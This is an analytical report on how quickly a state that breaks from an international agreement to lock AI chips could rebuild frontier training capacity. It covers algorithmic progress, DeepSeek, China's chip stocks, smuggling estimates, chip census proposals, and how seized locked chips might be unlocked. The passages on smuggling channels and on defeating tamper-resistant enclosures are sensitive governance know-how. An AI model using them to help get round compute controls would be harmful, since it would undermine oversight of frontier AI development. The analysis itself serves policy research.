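Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. It can save a lot of compute and experimentation, as MiniMax's use of Claude suggests. But it requires continued access to a good model, and a company that detects the extraction can close the accounts involved. Someone else must also have trained the better model first, so distillation can help a state follow the frontier but is probably a poor way to overtake it.

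Theft could suddenly improve a state's algorithms. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers what would happen if companies limited how good their pretrained models could get but kept doing research. They would accumulate methods they weren't allowed to use, and a thief or a company that broke the limit could catch up very quickly. A governance lock that capped training runs might have the same effect. The departing state would have its own unused methods as well as any it could steal, so its first large unlocked run might produce a much better model than its earlier ones would suggest.

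The state can also do its own research, but a shortage of compute makes this harder. Gundlach and colleagues note that an invention whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive or even harmful in a small test. A researcher with few chips would discard it. A compute-poor state would probably find fewer improvements than its rivals, and it would learn later than they do which ones work at scale.

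### A discount for everyone

Better algorithms reduce the compute a state needs to reach a fixed target, but they don't help it reach a target set relative to rivals, because the rivals use them too. If a rival has ten times the state's compute and a new method doubles what both can do with their chips, the rival is still ahead by a factor of ten. If the method works better at large scale, the gap grows.

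Training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold, so effective compute grows about 14-fold a year. A state with a constant stock of chips gets only the 2.8-fold gain from algorithms. It can match past capabilities with less and less compute, but it falls further behind the frontier each year.

Better algorithms also make it hard for the other keyholders to keep a particular capability out of reach. A lock that permits all runs below a fixed number of operations will permit more capable models every year. If the number of operations needed to reach a given capability halves every 8 months, the keyholders would have to cut the threshold to an eighth every two years to hold the permitted capability constant.

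### What DeepSeek did with few chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example of good algorithms making up for scarce hardware. According to its technical report, it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in just under two months. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3×10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a sixth as many as GPT-4.

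V3 came out 21 months after the original GPT-4 and beat it on most benchmarks. A sixfold saving in that time implies a halving time of about 8 months, or somewhat less because V3 was the better model. This fits Epoch AI's older estimate well, without assuming that DeepSeek had found an unusual source of efficiency. DeepSeek then seemed to catch up quickly with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and Epoch AI lists the speed of this among the debates that depend on software progress. DeepSeek's R1 came out four months after the first version of o1. By then OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, so followers had less to work out for themselves.

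The 2,048 chips were a small part of what DeepSeek had. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that the company had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips: roughly 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, a much weaker model made for the Chinese market. If each H20 counts as about 15% of an H100, in line with its rating, the total is about 25,000 H100e. DeepSeek has not confirmed the estimate. But it states in its own report that its published training cost leaves out earlier research and experiments, so a state would clearly need more than the final run used to repeat the achievement.

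DeepSeek also worked under much easier conditions than a locked-out state would. Its chips were American designs with mature software, and its researchers could read foreign literature and use foreign models. Its record is good evidence that a follower with tens of thousands of decent chips can get within a year or two of the frontier, but weaker evidence of what a state could do if it had to find its chips and its methods at the same time.

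### Training on scattered hardware

If a state's unlocked chips are spread across many sites, it may want to train one model on all of them. Newer methods let each site train its own copy for many steps before the sites combine their changes, so they don't have to exchange results constantly. The sites also compress what they send. These methods can reduce communication between sites several-hundredfold.

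The company Prime Intellect used such a method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, across continents. Training it on a trillion tokens took about 6×10<sup>22</sup> operations. In early 2026, volunteers working over the internet trained Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. This took nearly 5×10<sup>23</sup> operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 but about a thousandth as many as Grok 4. Both runs show that distance is manageable at this scale, but they provide little evidence about home computers because the participants used data-center chips.

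Reinforcement learning should be easier to distribute, because separate machines can generate attempts without communicating with each other. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, this way in 2025, though it started from an openly published model that another developer had pretrained.

Gaming cards would be attractive if the locks covered only data-center chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090, from 2022, has about a sixth of an H100's 16-bit rating, so the Grok 4 run would take nearly 900,000 of them at the same utilization. Their utilization would be lower because each card has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and lacks the fast direct links that data-center chips use to share a large model. A state with many gaming cards would do better to use them for generating attempts, running small models and testing ideas, and keep its data-center chips for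 pretraining.

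## Unlocked chips the state already holds

A state would probably start with many unlocked chips, because chipmakers would build locks into new chips first and keep selling unlocked ones until the locked design was ready. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. Ansari gives the same range and adds about four years for locked chips to become widespread, which puts wide deployment five and a half to eight years after serious work begins. More than two years after CNAS published its estimate, Ansari still found no working prototype, so most of that time probably lies ahead.

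The delay matters because the stock of unlocked chips is growing so fast. If the world's AI compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will quadruple in 18 months and grow 39-fold in four years, all of it unlocked, though the trend may not last that long. Once every new chip has a lock, the same growth would shrink the old chips' share of the world's compute to 40% after one year, 16% after two and less than 3% after four. But the number of old chips would hardly change, so a departing state would still have nearly every chip it bought before the changeover, even with locks on 97% of the world's compute.

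Firmware updates might lock some of the old chips too. CNAS suggests using such updates to put an early version of an operating license on exported chips, but also says existing security features need hardening before anyone relies on them against a determined opponent. It is therefore safer to count these chips as unlocked.

### Counting China's chips

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, counts every type of chip the newsletter could find in the country and converts each to H100e by its 8-bit speed.

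| Type | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 319,000 | 0.32 | 101,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| AMD, two models | 35,500 | 0.62 | 22,000 |
| Smuggled chips | Various | Various | 452,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 0.34 | 202,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 0.77 | 499,000 |
| Nine smaller Chinese designers | 1,195,000 | 0.17 | 204,000 |
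| Total | | | 1,820,000 |

Epoch AI's smuggling estimates provide a check on this total. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million H100e. It also says that the publicly alleged cases involve nearly 300,000 H100e, equal to a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself. That implies 1.2 million H100e from legal and domestic sources, or 1.86 million with the 660,000 smuggled H100e included.

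These figures are close partly because two differences roughly cancel. ChinaTalk has a lower estimate of smuggling, but it includes chips from the smaller Chinese designers, which Epoch AI's ownership data leave out. The figures also aren't independent, since ChinaTalk takes many of its chip numbers from Epoch AI and both draw on the same earlier study of smuggling. A reasonable central estimate for the end of 2025 is about 1.8 to 2 million H100e. Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggled chips runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, and that uncertainty alone would put the total anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8 million.

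The Chinese government's own count is hard to use. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025, where one petaFLOPS is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The announcement doesn't give the precision, and the total equals 1.6 million H100s at 16-bit precision but only 800,000 at 8-bit. The industry ministry's figure for June 2025, reported in Gu's *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (2025), was half as large, but the two figures come from different agencies, which may not count the same machines. Official capacity grew by 50.9% in the first half of 2026, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). If the stock in H100e grew as fast, China had about 2.7 to 3 million H100e by mid-2026.

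ChinaTalk's headline figure of 2.8 million H100e is higher because it includes about 1 million that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. A rebuild estimate should leave these out, since the other keyholders could cut off access to them.

China could reach the smallest training target without building anything. The H800s and smuggled chips, which are probably its best chips for training, come to about 570,000 H100e, almost four times the 146,000 needed for the Grok 4 run. The government would have to take them from their current users and connect enough of them, which could take months. The H20s add little to the total, but according to ChinaTalk, each one is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models because it has so much memory bandwidth. They would be valuable to a state that already had a good model.

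### Other countries and owners

*Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart by the bank MUFG based partly on Epoch AI's data, puts the United States' share of the world's AI compute at 75%, China's at 15%, the European Union's at less than 5% and everyone else's at 5%. Estimates of China's share depend heavily on the method. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts it at just over 5% without smuggled chips, and the totals above imply 8–10% with them. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gets about 11% from Epoch AI's data by measuring electrical power, which gives more weight to inefficient chips. The 8–10% figure is the most useful for a rebuild. Of a world stock of 22 million H100e, the European Union has less than 1.1 million, spread over 27 countries.

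Ownership is even more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, mostly in chips it designed itself. The cloud company CoreWeave had about 850,000. The American government could therefore gather most of the country's chips by dealing with a handful of companies, and would need less time than a state whose chips belong to hundreds of small firms.

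Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks chips by owner, not location. Location matters more for a rebuild, because a government can seize an American company's data center in its own territory but can't seize its own companies' servers abroad. A small country that hosts foreign data centers might be able to seize far more chips than its companies own.

Some of the chips a company owns may also be idle. Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of CoreWeave's compute at the end of 2025 was waiting for power. But ownership figures leave out chips that the manufacturer hasn't sold yet. Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion at the time, about 30% of its recent quarterly sales. Any finished chips stored on the state's territory would add to the state's stock.

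### How the stock wears out

A stock that the state can't replenish loses value as chips break, as spare parts run out and as newer chips leave it behind.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that during 54 days of training a language model on about 16,000 H100s, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times and faults in the chips' high-bandwidth memory interrupted it another 72 times. If each of these faults had permanently destroyed a different chip, Meta would have been losing about 9% of its chips a year. The real rate was almost certainly lower, because a restart or a repair fixes some faults.

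A locked-out state would find repairs harder. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and that it is unclear how well other engineers can fix them. Its count of China's stock does not subtract burned-out chips. AI chips usually sit eight to a server, so if 9% of chips fail at random in a year, only 47% of servers will still have all eight working. Technicians can combine the good parts of several broken servers, and a state without a supplier would have to do this routinely. It would also need spare power supplies, cooling parts and network equipment.

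Companies usually stop training their best models on a chip long before it breaks. According to IFP, recent generations have been used for frontier training for about four years on average. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Nvidia's Hopper generation, then about three years old. IFP expects this period to shorten because Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year instead of every two or three.

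These four years are a commercial lifetime, and a state without better chips could keep its existing ones in service for longer. The main drawback is higher electricity use. Epoch AI estimates from CoreWeave's disclosures that an H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw 1,472 watts, against 2,080 watts for Nvidia's newer B200, which is about 2.5 times as fast. The H100 therefore uses nearly 1.8 times as much power for the same rated work. Companies also keep old chips when compute is scarce. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired half of its 2022 fleet during 2023 but would retire nothing in 2026.

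An invented example shows how these losses add up over five years. Suppose a state has 1 million unlocked H100e when its supply stops. It loses 9% a year if every fault is permanent, or 3% (an assumed figure) if repairs go well. The world's stock starts at 22 million H100e and grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Years after supply stops | H100e left, 3% yearly loss | H100e left, 9% yearly loss | Share of world compute, 9% yearly loss |
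|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 970,000 | 910,000 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 941,000 | 828,000 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 913,000 | 754,000 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 885,000 | 686,000 | 0.08% |
| 5 | 859,000 | 624,000 | 0.03% |

Growth in the world's stock of chips reduces the state's share far more than chip failures do. Even if the world's stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, the state's share would fall to about 0.4% in five years. A constant failure rate is a simplification, since old equipment may break more often.

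If the target is fixed, better algorithms would more than make up for the broken chips, provided the state kept up with algorithmic progress. Even if algorithms improve only 1.6-fold a year, the slowest rate considered earlier, the compute needed to reach the target falls about tenfold in five years, while the state loses at most 38% of its chips.

### Consumer graphics cards

Gaming cards could be a further reserve, because a lock agreement might not cover them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, part of the work that developed flexHEG, think governments could probably exempt consumer cards. They say the best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker than data-center chips for AI and may be better value. But they doubt that enough cards exist for a large stockpile, and expect inspectors and intelligence agencies to notice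 quickly if a state or major company used them on a large scale. Detection would be easier the more of the supply one buyer took. They also think it would be impractical to recall the cards people already own, so locking new ones would do little to stop small-scale misuse.

Aarne and Petrie would exempt the cards only if governments made some effort to keep them from being useful in large clusters and to stop anyone from stockpiling them. They suggest a small tax on features such as fast networking, which most gamers don't need, and spot checks on whether distributors sold their cards to ordinary consumers.

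There is some evidence against relying on this. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that customers have already bought large numbers of gaming cards and connected them for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. Such cards can be cheaper than data-center chips and can offer a way around export controls. CNAS thought limited mechanisms on consumer cards might be useful if governments began to control exports of those cards.

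The argument from detection also works only while the state wants to stay in the agreement. A government that had openly broken with the other keyholders would have no reason to hide its purchases, so it could buy every card in the country's shops and offer to buy more from the public.

A state that collected consumer graphics cards would get less compute than one might expect from the number of cards. Suppose a country has 10 million cards like the RTX 4090, each rated at about a sixth of an H100. If the government collected a tenth of them, their combined rating would be 167,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). At half the utilization of data-center chips, they would provide only about 83,000 H100e of usable compute. The government would also have to build machines to hold a million cards. Estimates of national chip stocks generally leave out consumer cards, so a rebuild estimate should list them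 separately.

### Registering and recalling old chips

The other keyholders could try to shrink the stock before anyone leaves. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing data-center chips, based on chipmakers' records and government registries. Random inspections would then check that the registered owner still has the chips and hasn't put them into a powerful unregistered cluster. Aarne and Petrie hope owners would then return some chips to be fitted with flexHEG. They expect the census to cover most chips fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority. They don't expect it to be complete, because a government could press companies to falsify their records.

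Public data give a rough idea of how far such a census could get without anyone's cooperation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a particular company. These numbers match Epoch AI's totals in H100e, so they are probably not counts of physical chips. Another 1.12 million belonged to unspecified Chinese owners, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't necessarily reveal which building it is in, and Epoch AI had identified the facilities that house only about 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large ones.

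Registration alone leaves the number of unlocked chips unchanged. It tells the other keyholders roughly what a departing state would start with, which makes their own estimate of its rebuild time much better. Recall does reduce the number, and the effect is simple to calculate:

unlocked stock = undeclared chips + declared chips × (1 − share retrofitted or destroyed)

Suppose a state has 2 million H100e, declares 90% of it and lets the other keyholders retrofit 80% of what it declared. It would keep 560,000 unlocked H100e, of which 200,000 are undeclared and 360,000 declared. Even if every declared chip were retrofitted, the remaining 200,000 would be more than the Grok 4 run needs. Once nearly all the declared chips are retrofitted, what the state keeps depends mostly on its undeclared chips, so inspectors' ability to find those matters more than retrofitting the last declared ones.

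A state could also report working chips as broken and put them in storage. A state that had declared 1.8 million H100e could claim a believable 5% failure rate and remove 90,000 from the register in the first year. For flexHEG devices, Aarne and Petrie want a trusted facility to receive and destroy the failed ones. Applying the same rule to old chips would make this much harder, but an honest state would lose broken chips it might need for spare parts.

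## Buying and smuggling chips from abroad

A state that needs more unlocked chips than it holds can try to get them from other countries. Chinese companies facing US export controls have smuggled banned chips, legally bought weaker or specially licensed ones, and rented chips in foreign data centers. Smuggling is the hardest of these to measure, but it probably brought in the most compute in 2025.

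### How much compute smugglers brought into China

A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI's April 2026 study estimated the flow of smuggled chips separately at both points and combined the results.

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling at the export end, which it calls diversion, starts from 12 publicly alleged cases in 2024 and 2025 involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then raises the figure to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that journalists and investigators detected 25% of diverted compute, with a 90% interval of 10 to 80% (a note to the study gives 10 to 60%). The result is a median of 530,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

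A simplified calculation shows how much the estimated total depends on the detection rate. In the largest case, involving the server maker Supermicro, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the servers reached China. In the next largest, involving the cloud company Megaspeed, it assumes that between none and all of the missing chips did. Using the midpoints of these ranges reduces the 282,000 H100e to about 191,000, and a 20% allowance for inaccurate reporting reduces that to 153,000. The true total would then be about 610,000 H100e if the detection rate was 25%, 1.5 million if it was 10%, and 190,000 if it was 80%.

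Nobody has measured how often AI chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate for chip smuggling than for some other illegal trades, because catching a repeat offender can also expose earlier shipments.

The resale estimate, made at the Chinese end, multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists could find these vendors because selling export-controlled chips is legal in China and the vendors want customers. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 vendors each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors. Mid-range values of about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each give 120,000 chips, or nearly 150,000 once direct purchases are included. The full model, which covers both years, has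 a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. This gave the 660,000 H100e used earlier for China's stock, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging draws from two skewed distributions raises the median and narrows the interval, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Some cases also appear in both estimates. The true uncertainty may therefore be somewhat wider than the published interval.

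CNAS had earlier estimated smuggling for 2024, and ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025. The table compares their medians with Epoch AI's and gives 90% intervals in brackets.

| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
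| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The estimates differ more in compute than in number of chips because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers brought in more powerful chips. It thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. The Financial Times found that Blackwells were the most sought-after and widely available chips on the Chinese gray market in mid-2025, which supports Epoch AI's assumption. The general agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI modeled its resale estimate on CNAS's method.

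### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

These two cases make up almost 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of allegations, and no court has yet settled either one.

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. The scheme began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but gives a value only for those that went in April and May 2025, $510 million. At the same price per H100e, that is about 29,000 H100e.

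One defendant, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His trial is now due in March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

The evidence against Singapore-based Megaspeed is less direct. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 chips are equivalent to about 111,000 H100e, since most seem to be Blackwells. The gap doesn't show that the chips went to China, and if none did, the alleged total falls from 282,000 H100e to 171,000.

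The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore's police investigated suspected false declarations about server purchases and found insufficient evidence that the company's former chief executive had committed offenses. They are still investigating the company and six other people.

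On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. They now need a license to receive American goods and will probably not get one. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that, a week before the listing, Megaspeed said its business was lawful and complied with export controls. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department cited a significant risk of diversion but did not say that any had occurred.

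### What China bought legally

Before April 2025, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H20 freely, because Nvidia had designed it to stay within the export limits. They spent almost $18 billion on it, according to Epoch AI, and got the equivalent of only about 220,000 H100s. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a license for the chip. It relaxed its position that July, but by December it had approved only limited quantities, according to IFP. By then Chinese regulators had also banned imports of the H20, ostensibly to promote domestic chips.

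The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20 and counts as one H100e. In January 2026 the United States began to consider applications to export it to China, and later approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

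Deliveries were much smaller. They were still negligible in July (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received about 10,000 chips each (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026), and by November several large internet companies had similar amounts. The mainland had therefore probably received tens of thousands of H200s. Nvidia then announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

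Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve their import, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That number seems inconsistent with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion in sales of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At $25,000 each, roughly the price of an H100 in several of Epoch AI's smuggling cases, 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion, and $2.4 billion would buy only 96,000. Even 96,000 chips in Hong Kong would still be a useful reserve, since Beijing could let them in whenever it chose.

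China's government was holding back H200 purchases to protect its chip industry. A state trying to escape a lock would presumably take every unlocked chip it could get, so the H200 deliveries are a poor guide to how many it could buy. The more relevant risk is that the seller's government stops the trade, as the United States did with the H20.

### A yearly rate

The table gives these flows as yearly rates and shows how long each would take to supply the 146,000 H100e needed for the Grok 4 run.

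| Source of chips | H100e per year | Months to reach 146,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling in 2024 | 159,000 | 11 |
| Smuggling in 2025 | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) | 4 (1–9) |
| H20 purchases, 2024 to April 2025 | At least 165,000 | 11 or less |
| H200 purchases, if Nvidia repeated its last quarter all year | About 380,000 | 5 |

The threefold rise in smuggled compute between 2024 and 2025 came more from better chips than from more chips. The number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds, while their average computing power rose from 0.9 to 1.7 H100e. Smugglers will probably keep getting more compute per chip as long as they can obtain the newest generation.

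Partial evidence from 2025 suggests a lower rate. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of chips reached China in about three months, which Epoch AI converts to 44,000 H100e. At that pace, the annual total would be 176,000 H100e, just below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. But the newspaper counted only the trade its reporters could see, so its figure is a minimum and doesn't rule out the higher estimate.

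If the world's stock of AI compute grew 2.5-fold in 2025 to 22 million H100e, about 13 million of that was new. Smugglers would then have taken between 1% and 10% of the new compute, with a central estimate of just under 4%. A few percent of the world's new unlocked compute therefore seems a reasonable starting assumption for what a state with China's wealth and trade links could smuggle under similar controls.

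Money would probably not be the main obstacle. The Supermicro figures imply a manufacturer's price of about $18,000 per H100e, and Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times that. A year's supply at the 2025 rate would cost roughly $13 billion to $17 billion, less than Chinese companies paid for the much weaker H20s.

Gathering enough chips might take longer than paying for them. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A government that wanted a single large cluster would have to collect chips from many such buyers or take over the largest supply channels.

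### Renting chips in other countries

A state would probably lose access to any chips it rents abroad once it broke with the other keyholders, but it could train a model on them beforehand and bring the weights home.

The United States has recently made it harder for China to rent AI chips. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, a supplier needs a license to provide AI chips if it knows a data center will use them to offer companies headquartered in China more compute than about 760 H100s provide. The exact limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, and an H100 scores about 15,800. The limit applies to linked data centers as a group, and data centers already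 over it have 90 days to get a license.

### Why the rates may not carry over to locked chips

Chinese smugglers worked in a market where every new AI chip was unlocked. If chipmakers switched to locked designs everywhere, unlocked chips would come only from old stock and from any manufacturer outside the agreement. The used market might peak a few years after the switch, when cloud companies replaced their last unlocked chips. The other keyholders could shrink it by buying or destroying those chips as they came out of service.

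A smuggled chip with a lock might be worth very little. If its license expired, it would soon stop working unless the state could break the lock. If the lock restricted only large training jobs, smuggling would increase the state's inference capacity much more than its training capacity.

Enforcement would probably be stricter too. American enforcement against China was slow while most of these chips were moving. The Commerce Department took about two years from opening its Megaspeed investigation to blacklisting the company, though Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025. Before November 2026, the department had added nobody to the Entity List for more than a year. Reuters reported that it held off on listing more than 100 companies already flagged as security risks because the administration wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Keyholders who had agreed on locks to keep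 one another in check would have a stronger reason to act quickly, and a register of chips would help them notice missing ones.

The November rule also requires U.S. licenses to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for many American-owned operations. Epoch AI suggests that the recent disruption of several large smuggling operations may also reduce the flow. Two cases account for most of the known trade, so closing a few channels could reduce it substantially.

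Suppose, for illustration, that a state could smuggle 480,000 H100e a year in a market like that of 2025. If the trade in unlocked chips shrank to a tenth of that size, and tighter checks stopped half of what would otherwise get through, the state would get 24,000 H100e a year. Collecting enough chips for the Grok 4 run would then take about six years instead of four months.

A determined government might do better than this. The Chinese gray market was largely commercial, and a state with an urgent need could pay higher prices and accept more diplomatic damage than private buyers would. It could also look for a friendly country outside the agreement willing to sell its old chips openly. But its best opportunity would come before the switch to locked chips. Two years of smuggling at the 2025 rate would bring in nearly a million unlocked H100e, and a state still in good standing could simply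 buy them.

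## What a state gains by seizing locked chips

Once every new AI chip has a lock, most of the good chips on a state's territory will be locked. The government could seize them within days, but it is hard to say how useful they would then be. A capable state might get some of them working after a delay, so an estimate of rebuild time should use a range of guesses about how many chips and how long a delay. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares requiring several parties' approval to distributing a veto, and argues that a diverted chip isn't useful without that approval. The estimate should not assume that seized chips are useless, as this argument implies, or that they are all unlocked from the first day.

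A state may also be able to use a seized cluster immediately, until its licenses expire. If licenses last three months and the state seizes 100,000 H100s just after a renewal, it can run them for about 90 days. That is 9 million chip-days, compared with 14.6 million for the Grok 4 run. If the lock also requires approval for large jobs, the state could use this time only for small ones. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) suggests licenses that last days, which would leave the state very little time. In that design, a chip's allowance also starts at zero whenever it powers on, so the state would lose any remaining time if it switched the chips off to move them.

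Some locks would leave the chips partly usable after the license expires. Under the milder RAND scheme, which reduces a chip to 1% of its performance, 100,000 H100s would still do the work of 1,000. Aarne and Petrie discuss a fallback that would always let small clusters run anything, though they expect it to be very hard to build into early versions.

### Tamper-evident, tamper-resistant and tamper-proof

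A tamper-evident device shows signs of interference that an inspector can find later. A tamper-resistant one makes interference slow, expensive or likely to ruin the device. A tamper-proof one would defeat every attempt. People use "tamper-proof" loosely. The flexHEG proposal applies the term to its enclosure, but Aarne and Petrie say nobody could assume at first that the enclosure was perfectly tamper-proof, and they want random inspections as well.

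Ansari argues that how strong a lock must be depends on who is attacking it. Against companies and criminal groups, a lock is good enough if breaking it costs more than complying. States have specialized laboratories for taking chips apart, so Ansari does not expect a lock to stop them from breaking into every chip. The realistic aim is for the attack to leave evidence, much as international nuclear inspectors rely on detecting cheating rather than making it impossible. Ansari also thinks that even a very capable state would find it uneconomical to break the locks on thousands of chips one at a time.

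This standard is much more useful against a state that wants to cheat while staying in the agreement than against one that seizes chips openly, since everybody already knows what the second state has done. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, another part of the flexHEG work, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for checking what a chip has done. To guarantee what it will do, they say, the enclosure must also disable the chip permanently before an intruder can get control of it.

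The second kind of enclosure matters more for rebuild time, and it will probably come later. Petrie and Aarne would start with a tamper-evident enclosure that could be ready in one to three years. They suggest that protection against an open attack by a state might need a separate project, perhaps run by governments with classified knowledge of hardware security. The first locks could therefore reveal cheating well but resist rather poorly once a state has seized the chips. Petrie's off-switch has a more demanding goal. It is meant mainly to stop a secret billion-dollar project outside any government, but Petrie also considers a state that openly tries to unlock chips it holds.

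Existing security hardware gives only a rough idea of what is possible. According to Petrie and Aarne, four commercial devices held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware, in April 2025. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and find the cost per device hard to estimate.

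An AI chip is also harder to enclose than these devices. It can give off 1,200 watts of heat and must exchange data with other chips at very high speed, so the enclosure has to let heat and data through. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as unsolved and says there is limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. O'Gara and colleagues also list protection against states as an open challenge.

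### Development time, time per chip and losses

Three quantities determine how quickly a state could use seized chips. Development time is how long its engineers need to find a reliable way to make one chip work without approval, which they must do once for each lock design. Time per chip is how long they then need to apply that method to each chip. The share lost is the fraction of chips that they ruin, or that disable themselves, in the process.

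time until the last chip is ready = development time + (chips × hours per chip) / (workstations × hours worked per day)

working chips = chips seized × (1 − share lost)

Aarne and Petrie expect a state to unlock chips gradually if each one takes skilled labor, but they can't rule out a flaw that would let it unlock many quickly.

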